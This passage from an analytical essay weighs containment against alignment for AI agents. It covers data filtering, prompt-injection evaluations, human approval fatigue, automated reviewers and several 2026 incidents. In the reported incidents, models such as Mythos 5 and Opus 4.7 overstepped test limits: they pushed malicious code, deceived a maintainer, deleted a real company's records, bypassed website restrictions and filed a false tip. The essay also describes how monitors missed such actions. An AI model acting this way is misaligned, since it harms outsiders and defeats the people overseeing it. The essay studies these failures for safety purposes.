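The most important result is that filtering withstood further training better than circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. After more training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The filtered models also resisted deliberate attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

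This is one of the clearest cases in AI of an added safeguard eroding while the removal of a hazard lasts. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the model and blocks access to it, so ordinary use by a well-meaning customer can undo the protection. Filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model, so there is nothing to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, although they think suitable data could be hard to obtain.

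Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped here, so combining the methods gave better protection than either alone. But no combination withstood further training and supplied information together. A company that keeps its model on its own servers might make use of this limitation by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

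Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular document. If so, filtering can make a misaligned model less dangerous, but it can't replace alignment.

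### Whether the gap lasts as models improve

These models were small, so filtering also needs to be tested on larger ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of different sizes, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters, and tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared filtering whole documents out of the training data with filtering out individual tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering documents, with less damage to related subjects such as biology.

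Filtering became more effective as models grew. The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On medical exam questions, the filtered models scored roughly at chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford found that they could still train these models to refuse medical questions, which some researchers had doubted.

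A growing gap doesn't mean that the unwanted ability stays low, however. Suppose that a model's error on a subject falls in proportion to C^(−b), where C is the computing power used for training, and that filtering reduces the exponent from b to b′. The filtered model then matches an unfiltered one trained with computing power proportional to

C^(b′/b)

and the factor by which filtering slows learning grows in proportion to

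C^(1 − b′/b)

If b′ were half of b, training with 100 times the computing power would make the slowdown ten times as large. But the filtered model would still improve as much as an unfiltered one would with ten times the computing power. Safety depends on whether the model can do the dangerous thing, and a sufficiently large filtered model might be able to, even if an unfiltered one would be far better at it.

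While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained without these cuts.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
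|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (previous model) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Scores near the top of a scale have little room to differ, so a harder test might show a larger gap.

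There are at least two likely reasons why filtering did so much less here than in the experiments on biology and medicine. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the filtering could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Second, exploiting a flaw in a program draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model can lack a fact about a virus and still be excellent at everything else, but it is hard to imagine an excellent programmer who couldn't learn to find security flaws.

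Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing what freely available models could do, which is more modest than making the model safe. It argued that open access also helps people who defend software. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights became public in early November. Anyone can now train the model on security material, and nobody can recall the copies.

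Filtering could also become harder for developers to justify. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when computing power is plentiful and data is scarce, models do best with no filter at all. That study was about removing low-quality text rather than dangerous text, but a developer short of data would still have a reason to restore the 8% that was filtered out, and cost is one reason safeguards erode. Filtering individual tokens should reduce this pressure because it discards less.

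Withholding knowledge looks promising for specialised facts that a model could not easily work out or look up. It looks much weaker for skills that come with general ability, which seem to include hacking. A more capable model will probably also be better at using information it is given, which Rathi and Radford's measurements do not capture.

### Withholding agency

Bengio's Scientist AI design would go further and remove the system's ability to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that forms theories about the causes of what people observe, then uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It would have no lasting goals or awareness of its own situation, and would do nothing except calculate probabilities.

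An ordinary language model without tools can't act either, but it learned to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then usually train it to pursue tasks. Scientist AI would model the world instead of what people write about it. According to the proposal, removing either a system's goals or its means of acting would stop it from being an agent, but the design restricts both as a precaution.

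One objection is that users want things done. A company that wants its software fixed will get more from an agent that fixes it than from a system that estimates how likely a given repair is to work. Users could also turn the estimating system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which command is most likely to complete a task, running that command, and reporting the result. A simple program could automate these steps.

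This objection is serious, but it doesn't make the design useless. Scientific research needs good predictions and explanations as well as actions, and a person could carry out the experiments. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the probability is too high. The guardrail's value would depend on how accurate its estimates were and whether it missed the same dangers as the agent.

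People would still need to trust that the system had no goals. The proposal discusses how Scientist AI might become an agent if someone modified it or if agency emerged unintentionally during training. Even a system without goals can affect the world through its answers. For example, a forecast of a bank run might help cause one. The case for Scientist AI rests on arguments about how such a system should behave, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for CaMeL or data filtering, which researchers have built and measured.

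### A better-trained model or an added reviewer

One evaluation compared the effect of switching models with the effect of adding a safeguard. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs tested coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. In real use, a successful attack could have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results.

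| Model | Added safeguard | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic reviewer | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's latest models at the time, on average | None | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, which includes a classifier | 0% |

The reviewer reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about 3.3. Without added safeguards, attacks on that model succeeded about 211 times as often as attacks on Anthropic's models, and with the reviewer they succeeded about 65 times as often.

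The large ratios are imprecise because they depend on very few successes. If the 0.09% is an average over three models with 720 attempts each, it represents about two successful attacks in 2,160. A true rate of around 0.3% would be compatible with that count and would reduce the ratio of 65 to about 20. The results for auto mode are also less certain than they look. With zero successes in 720 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4% if every attempt was independent, but about 4% if the ten attempts at each scenario were so alike that they should count as one.

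Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model that does not appear in the results. This might have made the test harder for newer Claude models if they shared its weaknesses, or easier if Anthropic had since trained them to resist the kinds of attack that worked on it. Anthropic did not have access to the scenarios, so it probably did not prepare for them deliberately. The evaluation left out the safeguards built into each company's own browser extensions, and OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards.

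The factor of 3.3 is the better causal estimate, because the model stayed the same and the main change was OpenAI's reviewer. The factor of 211 compares models from different companies, which differ in much more than their training to resist prompt injection. Still, training probably explains much of such a large difference. For this kind of attack, choosing a more resistant model appears to have helped far more than adding a reviewer to a less resistant one.

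This is evidence against relying on an automatic reviewer to make up for a vulnerable model, but not against removing access. The reviewer had to recognise each dangerous action, and, as with Yang's AI judges, some of the actions it missed may have been hard for the model to recognise too. Removing access doesn't depend on recognising dangerous actions. But when the task requires the sensitive data, access to it can't be removed, so the model's trained resistance matters most.

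## AI agents in use: human approval and reported incidents

When a task requires access that developers cannot remove, many systems ask a person to approve the agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. These prompts depend on the user's attention, take time, are rarely needed and are easy to switch off. Each of these traits makes safeguards in industry more likely to erode. Because each answer is recorded, the erosion of these prompts is better measured than that of any other safeguard on AI agents.

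### How people answer approval prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%.

Careful users can also have high approval rates. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands. Newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, which would raise approval rates without users becoming less careful. But users can write rules that let routine commands run without a prompt, and those who are tired of prompts can switch them off. The remaining prompts should therefore include a larger share worth rejecting, and the users who see them should be those who still want to be asked.

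Many users avoid at least some approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Few of the rules were narrow. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad because they allowed any program written in a common language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

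Anthropic's usage data also show that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often while it works, which suggests that the rise isn't only due to neglect. Some have probably switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That makes sense for mistakes a user can spot and undo, such as edits to the wrong file. It is little help when the agent deletes shared branches, because the command finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

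Users' impatience with approval prompts is understandable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programmer needs ten seconds to read a prompt properly and that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The programmer would then spend nearly three hours reading prompts for each dangerous command caught. That time is worth spending if the command would have wiped a production database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file, and the user can't tell which without reading the prompt.

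Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few questions about things they care about than to a long series of small ones.

### An experiment with planted commands

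Approval rates can't show how many dangerous commands people miss, because nobody knows how many of the commands were dangerous. To measure this, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which could not run either way. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews commands in the user's place in auto mode.

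The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer stopped 937, or 89%.

People also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat, which is evidence that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Habit or fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. People who click through quickly see more prompts, so the least careful testers may have received a disproportionate share of the later dangerous commands.

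The starting point matters more than the decline. Even early on, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most would have got through even if nobody's attention had slipped. Either the approval prompt was a weak safeguard from the beginning, or the testers had already learned to click "approve" elsewhere.

Anthropic's counts also make it possible to work out how far the two kinds of review overlap.

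| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who checks commands after the automatic reviewer can add protection only on the 116 commands the reviewer allowed. The testers caught six of these, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16, or 13.6%. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if every trial were independent, but the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. Using both kinds of review would have cut the overall miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

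The reviewer adds far more to the person's checks than the person adds to the reviewer's. It stopped 800 of the 910 commands that testers approved, or 88%, which is nearly the same as its rate on the whole set.

On these figures, the commands that the AI reviewer missed were also harder for people to catch, despite how different people are from models. Some commands were similarly hard for all the AI judges in Yang's study. People caught 13.6% of commands overall but only 5% of those the reviewer missed, where a human check was needed. Even the 13.6% is an average over sessions in which attention was falling.

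This result applies to a person who answers every prompt. Someone who saw only a few doubtful cases might examine each one much more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this. The question matters for auto mode because it goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and those are the sessions where something is most likely to be wrong.

The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose by approving. Someone protecting their own company's database would probably catch more. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without asking for approval. These are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the right figure for programmers in general, but they would have to account for a very large gap to reverse the comparison. Anthropic still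 advises people to review changes to important production systems themselves, which is consistent with the results if such reviews are infrequent and the reviewer cares about the system.

### Replacing the person with a model

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Fatigue doesn't affect auto mode's automated reviewer, but its designers still had to decide how often it should interrupt people.

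It works in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, checks each action that isn't plainly harmless, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured the second stage's effect on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its staff and on the 52 real cases of overstepping.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions let through |
|---|---|---|
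| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted about two and a half times as many misses to cut needless blocks to about a twentieth. A reviewer that stopped one harmless action in 12 would miss less, but it would annoy its users, and they could switch it off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

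The share of overstepping actions a safeguard stops is roughly its catch rate multiplied by the share of risky work during which people leave it on. The strict version catches 93.4% of these actions and the lenient one 83%, so the strict version stops more only if people leave it on at least 89% as often (0.83 ÷ 0.934). If they kept the strict version on for half their risky work and the lenient one for 90%, the strict one would stop 47% of overstepping actions and the lenient one 75%. Nobody has published how the rate of needless blocks affects usage, but the figures on bypassing suggest that the effect is substantial.

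Anthropic also made the reviewer's protection harder to weaken. It stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computation. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest permission rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the reviewer. The rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, so users can still undo the protection, but only deliberately.

Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment, though weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how serious any harm was. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept approving by hand may have been doing riskier work.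 The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm across all sessions.

Changing an automatic reviewer to catch more attacks can also make it miss some it used to catch, and developers need a new test to find them. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against those it missed. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

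The reviewer's failure rate therefore varied with the kind of case. It missed 17% of real overstepping, 11% of the planted commands, and 7% of Apollo's attacks after the repairs. The amount of harm that gets through also depends on how often the model attempts it, as the Trajectory Labs comparison showed for prompt injection.

### AISI's test with the internet left open

Several of the serious incidents of 2026 happened in tests where developers and evaluators had deliberately switched off safeguards like these. AISI's *Incident Report* described one in August. AISI had asked agents to find protected data in a simulated computer network, which is a standard test of hacking ability. In some runs, the agents acted against real people and organisations instead.

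| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

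The runs lacked three limits. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had built live monitoring of the runs. The sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

AISI had judged the risk of the open connection acceptable for earlier models. Protection eroded as models became more capable, even though the setting stayed the same, and by its own account AISI did not revisit its judgement quickly enough. AISI also hadn't told the agents to keep away from outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Confidence in the models' dispositions had helped to keep the limits on them loose, which is close to what Sagan feared would happen when guards rely on each other.

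The agents' dispositions clearly played a part too. Nobody instructed the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Mythos 5 was the worst, though Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies when they recreated the situation.

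The counts are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others, and later agents found and used them. The five other models had no such runs, but that is consistent with a rate of up to about 7% for the group, and a much higher rate for any one of them. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside these conditions.

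A human reviewer stopped the worst attempt, even though the paid testers missed more than 80% of what they saw. The reviewer was the project's own maintainer, judging a proposal from a stranger, which is a very different job from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a barrier that would hold against a more capable agent.

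AISI responded mainly by tightening the limits on its tests. Evaluators must now justify internet access instead of getting it by default, and AISI is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

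### Isolation that failed at Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike AISI, Anthropic did not know that agents in some of its own tests could reach the internet. In September it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the outside company that built all the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. As with the level switch at Buncefield, the limit appeared to work but did not.

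Some of these cases caused real harm. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 misidentified a real company as the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked a real target.

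Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that what the models wrote did not justify such strong conclusions about what they believed. By then, its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the records, sometimes changing the evidence they were given, to test whether they would act differently.

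The three models the researchers studied closely had gone wrong in different ways. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier work were much more likely to recognise a real system, so pursuing the task seems to have distorted how the model read the evidence. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target, but attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's restraint was partly luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

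None of the instructions plainly stated which systems were off limits. Such a statement might well have prevented the attack by Opus 4.7, but it would have been less reliable with Mythos 5, which kept finding reasons to continue.

OpenAI had a comparable failure in July. According to Paubox, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were behind a security incident during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran in isolation. The isolation failed, and the models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* lists coverage of a post-mortem that pointed to a lack of visibility into what AI agents were doing. If so, monitoring was also weak. The tendency to go beyond the task was not limited to OpenAI's models. Anthropic built tests that included a situation based on parts of this incident,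 and of the models it tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to attack outsiders or leave its sandbox.

Anthropic believes that none of its own incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It adds that Claude should "behave appropriately when other layers fail". Both points seem right, because either a closed connection or a more careful model would have been enough to prevent the incidents. Closing the connection was a known fix that someone had already tried to apply. It was less clear how to make the model more careful, because Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's distorted reasoning in its training and could not identify a single cause.

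In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training reduces distorted reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have improved through training or because they recognise tests. In September, by contrast, AISI found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models.

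### Unintended actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US federal, state and local government websites. Claude had used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and considered them much less severe than the break-ins.

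The limits that existed in these cases were weak. A website that asks for a fee relies partly on visitors accepting the restriction, and in most of the cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This looks like the overeagerness in Anthropic's incident log. People also find ways around restrictions, but an agent can try many more of them in an afternoon, so a barrier that was adequate for people may not be for agents.

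Sensitive web forms are the hardest case for containment, because a website that invites public submissions has to accept them from strangers, and a filter would have to determine whether each one was appropriate. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), in Fortune, describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. No permission setting on the website would have distinguished that tip from a real one. Anthropic could have prevented it by keeping the agent off the live internet or by training it not to make such submissions.

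Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It also notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Tests can use copies of websites instead, but customers who want an agent to fill in forms for them need it to have live access.

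### How the incidents came to light

How quickly people noticed unsanctioned activity depended on whether anyone was monitoring the connection. In AISI's test, the activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The team took three days to notice because it was relying on general security monitoring, which picked up the traffic but not the actions behind it.

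Other incidents stayed hidden for much longer. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after a two-month delay, which they called unacceptable. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search missed some relevant records. The fourth happened in January but was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

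Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That it found all four is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, and Claude could share some blind spots with the models it was checking, which come from the same family.

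Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have stopped the three incidents it had studied most closely. The misuse filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the auto mode reviewer would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Distorted reasoning can therefore cause harm and also disable a check against it, a common-cause failure in which a model's trained disposition and a safeguard fail together.

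Monitoring may also become less reliable in general. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

The companies have responded with new limits and slower development. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic reassigned some teams and required them to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken measures such as releasing models to selected partners first, delaying some releases or pausing some training. Anthropic gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. It also added pre-release tests for distorted reasoning and recklessness, because its earlier tests had given no warning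 of misalignment this severe.

The most direct change is a classifier that monitors tests as they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that when a model aggressively probes the edge of its environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests for escapes. In tests run inside its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources, but it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used. None of these led to outside systems being compromised.

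## How effort is divided now and how it might be

The incidents of 2026 led Anthropic and OpenAI to spend more on isolating and monitoring their agents. It is harder to say how much a laboratory should spend on this compared with training better dispositions, partly because laboratories have disclosed little about their current spending.

### What laboratories say they do

In its 2025 approach to safety, Google DeepMind combines alignment, which it treats as a model-level defence, with system-level defences such as monitoring and limits on access.

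The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says its members use a similar mixture. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter training data, run classifiers on what users send and what models produce, and restrict what models can access. The forum notes that a better-aligned model might need fewer restrictions on access. That is reasonable if the evidence of alignment is good, but similar confidence was partly why the limits in AISI's hacking test stayed too loose.

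In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. A month earlier, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Both documents mainly concern models' dispositions, even when they discuss control. Under Microsoft's draft, for example, a model must accept being shut down, which training has to achieve, whereas the emergency brake in Nadella's essay should work whether or not the model accepts it.

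Anthropic's policy brings the two approaches together more explicitly. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists levels of capability that call for extra precautions. At each level it sets out what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. One level covers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage. There, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. At first the argument can rest mainly on what the systems are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it will probably need some combination of:

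- restrictions on access, and reviews of the code that models write;
- tests showing that models cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed;
- monitoring of what models do inside the company;
- evidence that models lack the tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

Only the last item is about dispositions, but the policy does not specify how much weight each item should carry. For AI that can automate most AI research, Anthropic wants a stronger argument of the same kind, one that accounts for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. That possibility matters for both approaches, because a model that helps run the tests could distort the results for the safeguards as well as for its own behaviour.

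None of these documents states a budget for either approach.

### Published commitments as safeguards

A public commitment is also a safeguard, meant to make a company take a costly precaution even if it would prefer not to when the time comes. Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

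Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026, explaining that the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer trial in a biology laboratory, which Anthropic supported, also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models arrive before such trials finish. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

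The July policy adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison supports the critics at least as well, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing that he would want to get free when he heard the Sirens.

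Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any laboratory's safety promises as worthless. In a second post, Mowshowitz writes that people relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Critics also ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

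Anthropic's reasons have some merit. A pause by one company might achieve little, and a promise that a company would not keep misleads everyone who relies on it. But Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. The promise was easy to keep while the dangerous thresholds were far away, and Anthropic dropped it as they came closer. The company says it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

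The commitment met several of the conditions under which industrial safeguards erode. Keeping it would have been expensive, the need for it had not yet arisen, and the company it was supposed to restrain could rewrite it. The commitment failed, but Anthropic announced and explained the change. It also rejected the quieter option of defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them.

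Some earlier changes were smaller. In its record of revisions, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of capability tests three days past a three-month deadline. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied a stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible, but each decision about the shuttle's damaged rings also seemed sensible to the engineers at the time. Other revisions strengthened the policy. Since April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

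Anthropic credits its old commitment to pause with pushing the company to build better classifiers against biological and chemical weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It has replaced that commitment with others that apply if it is confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. It also publishes goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and grades its own progress. It completed two of these goals in April 2026, when it started two ambitious security projects and wrote an internal report on how long to keep data. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks best, but any company can do that, so this adds no protection.

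An American nuclear operator cannot change the 72-hour limit on running without an emergency cooling system just because the limit has become expensive. Anthropic's own policy states that having third parties judge developers' safety arguments would probably be the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. Regulators can weaken rules too, as the EPA's reversals on safer technologies show, but they usually have to do so in public and give others a chance to object, which at least slows the changes down.

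### Research effort and running costs

The closest thing to a published budget is a figure for computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures that the company thinks could help outsiders follow AI development, including one of how the company allocates computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the estimate for one week, 13 to 20 July.

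The 6% is an incomplete measure of effort. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so a team of 50 people studying deception might use very little. The figure also does not separate alignment from containment, and because it leaves out the classifiers, it misses a large part of the computing power used for containment.

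For containment, the resources needed to run a safeguard can matter more than those needed to invent it. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the computing used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If it covered a quarter of a company's computing, it would add 5% to the total. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, while it strengthened its own research systems and tested them by attacking them. A count of researchers or computers would not include delays like this.

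Oversight also takes people's attention. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 records a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. Reviewers therefore have more time to think than a programmer who must approve every command, but they rely on automatic checks to choose the right 50.

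Training a disposition into a model costs a lot before release and relatively little afterwards, although developers have to repeat the tests whenever they modify the model. A monitor adds a cost every time someone uses the model, so a laboratory could have eight times as many researchers working on alignment as on containment and still spend more on containment overall. As use grows, a cheaper or less thorough monitor could save more money, and cost is one of the pressures that erode safeguards.

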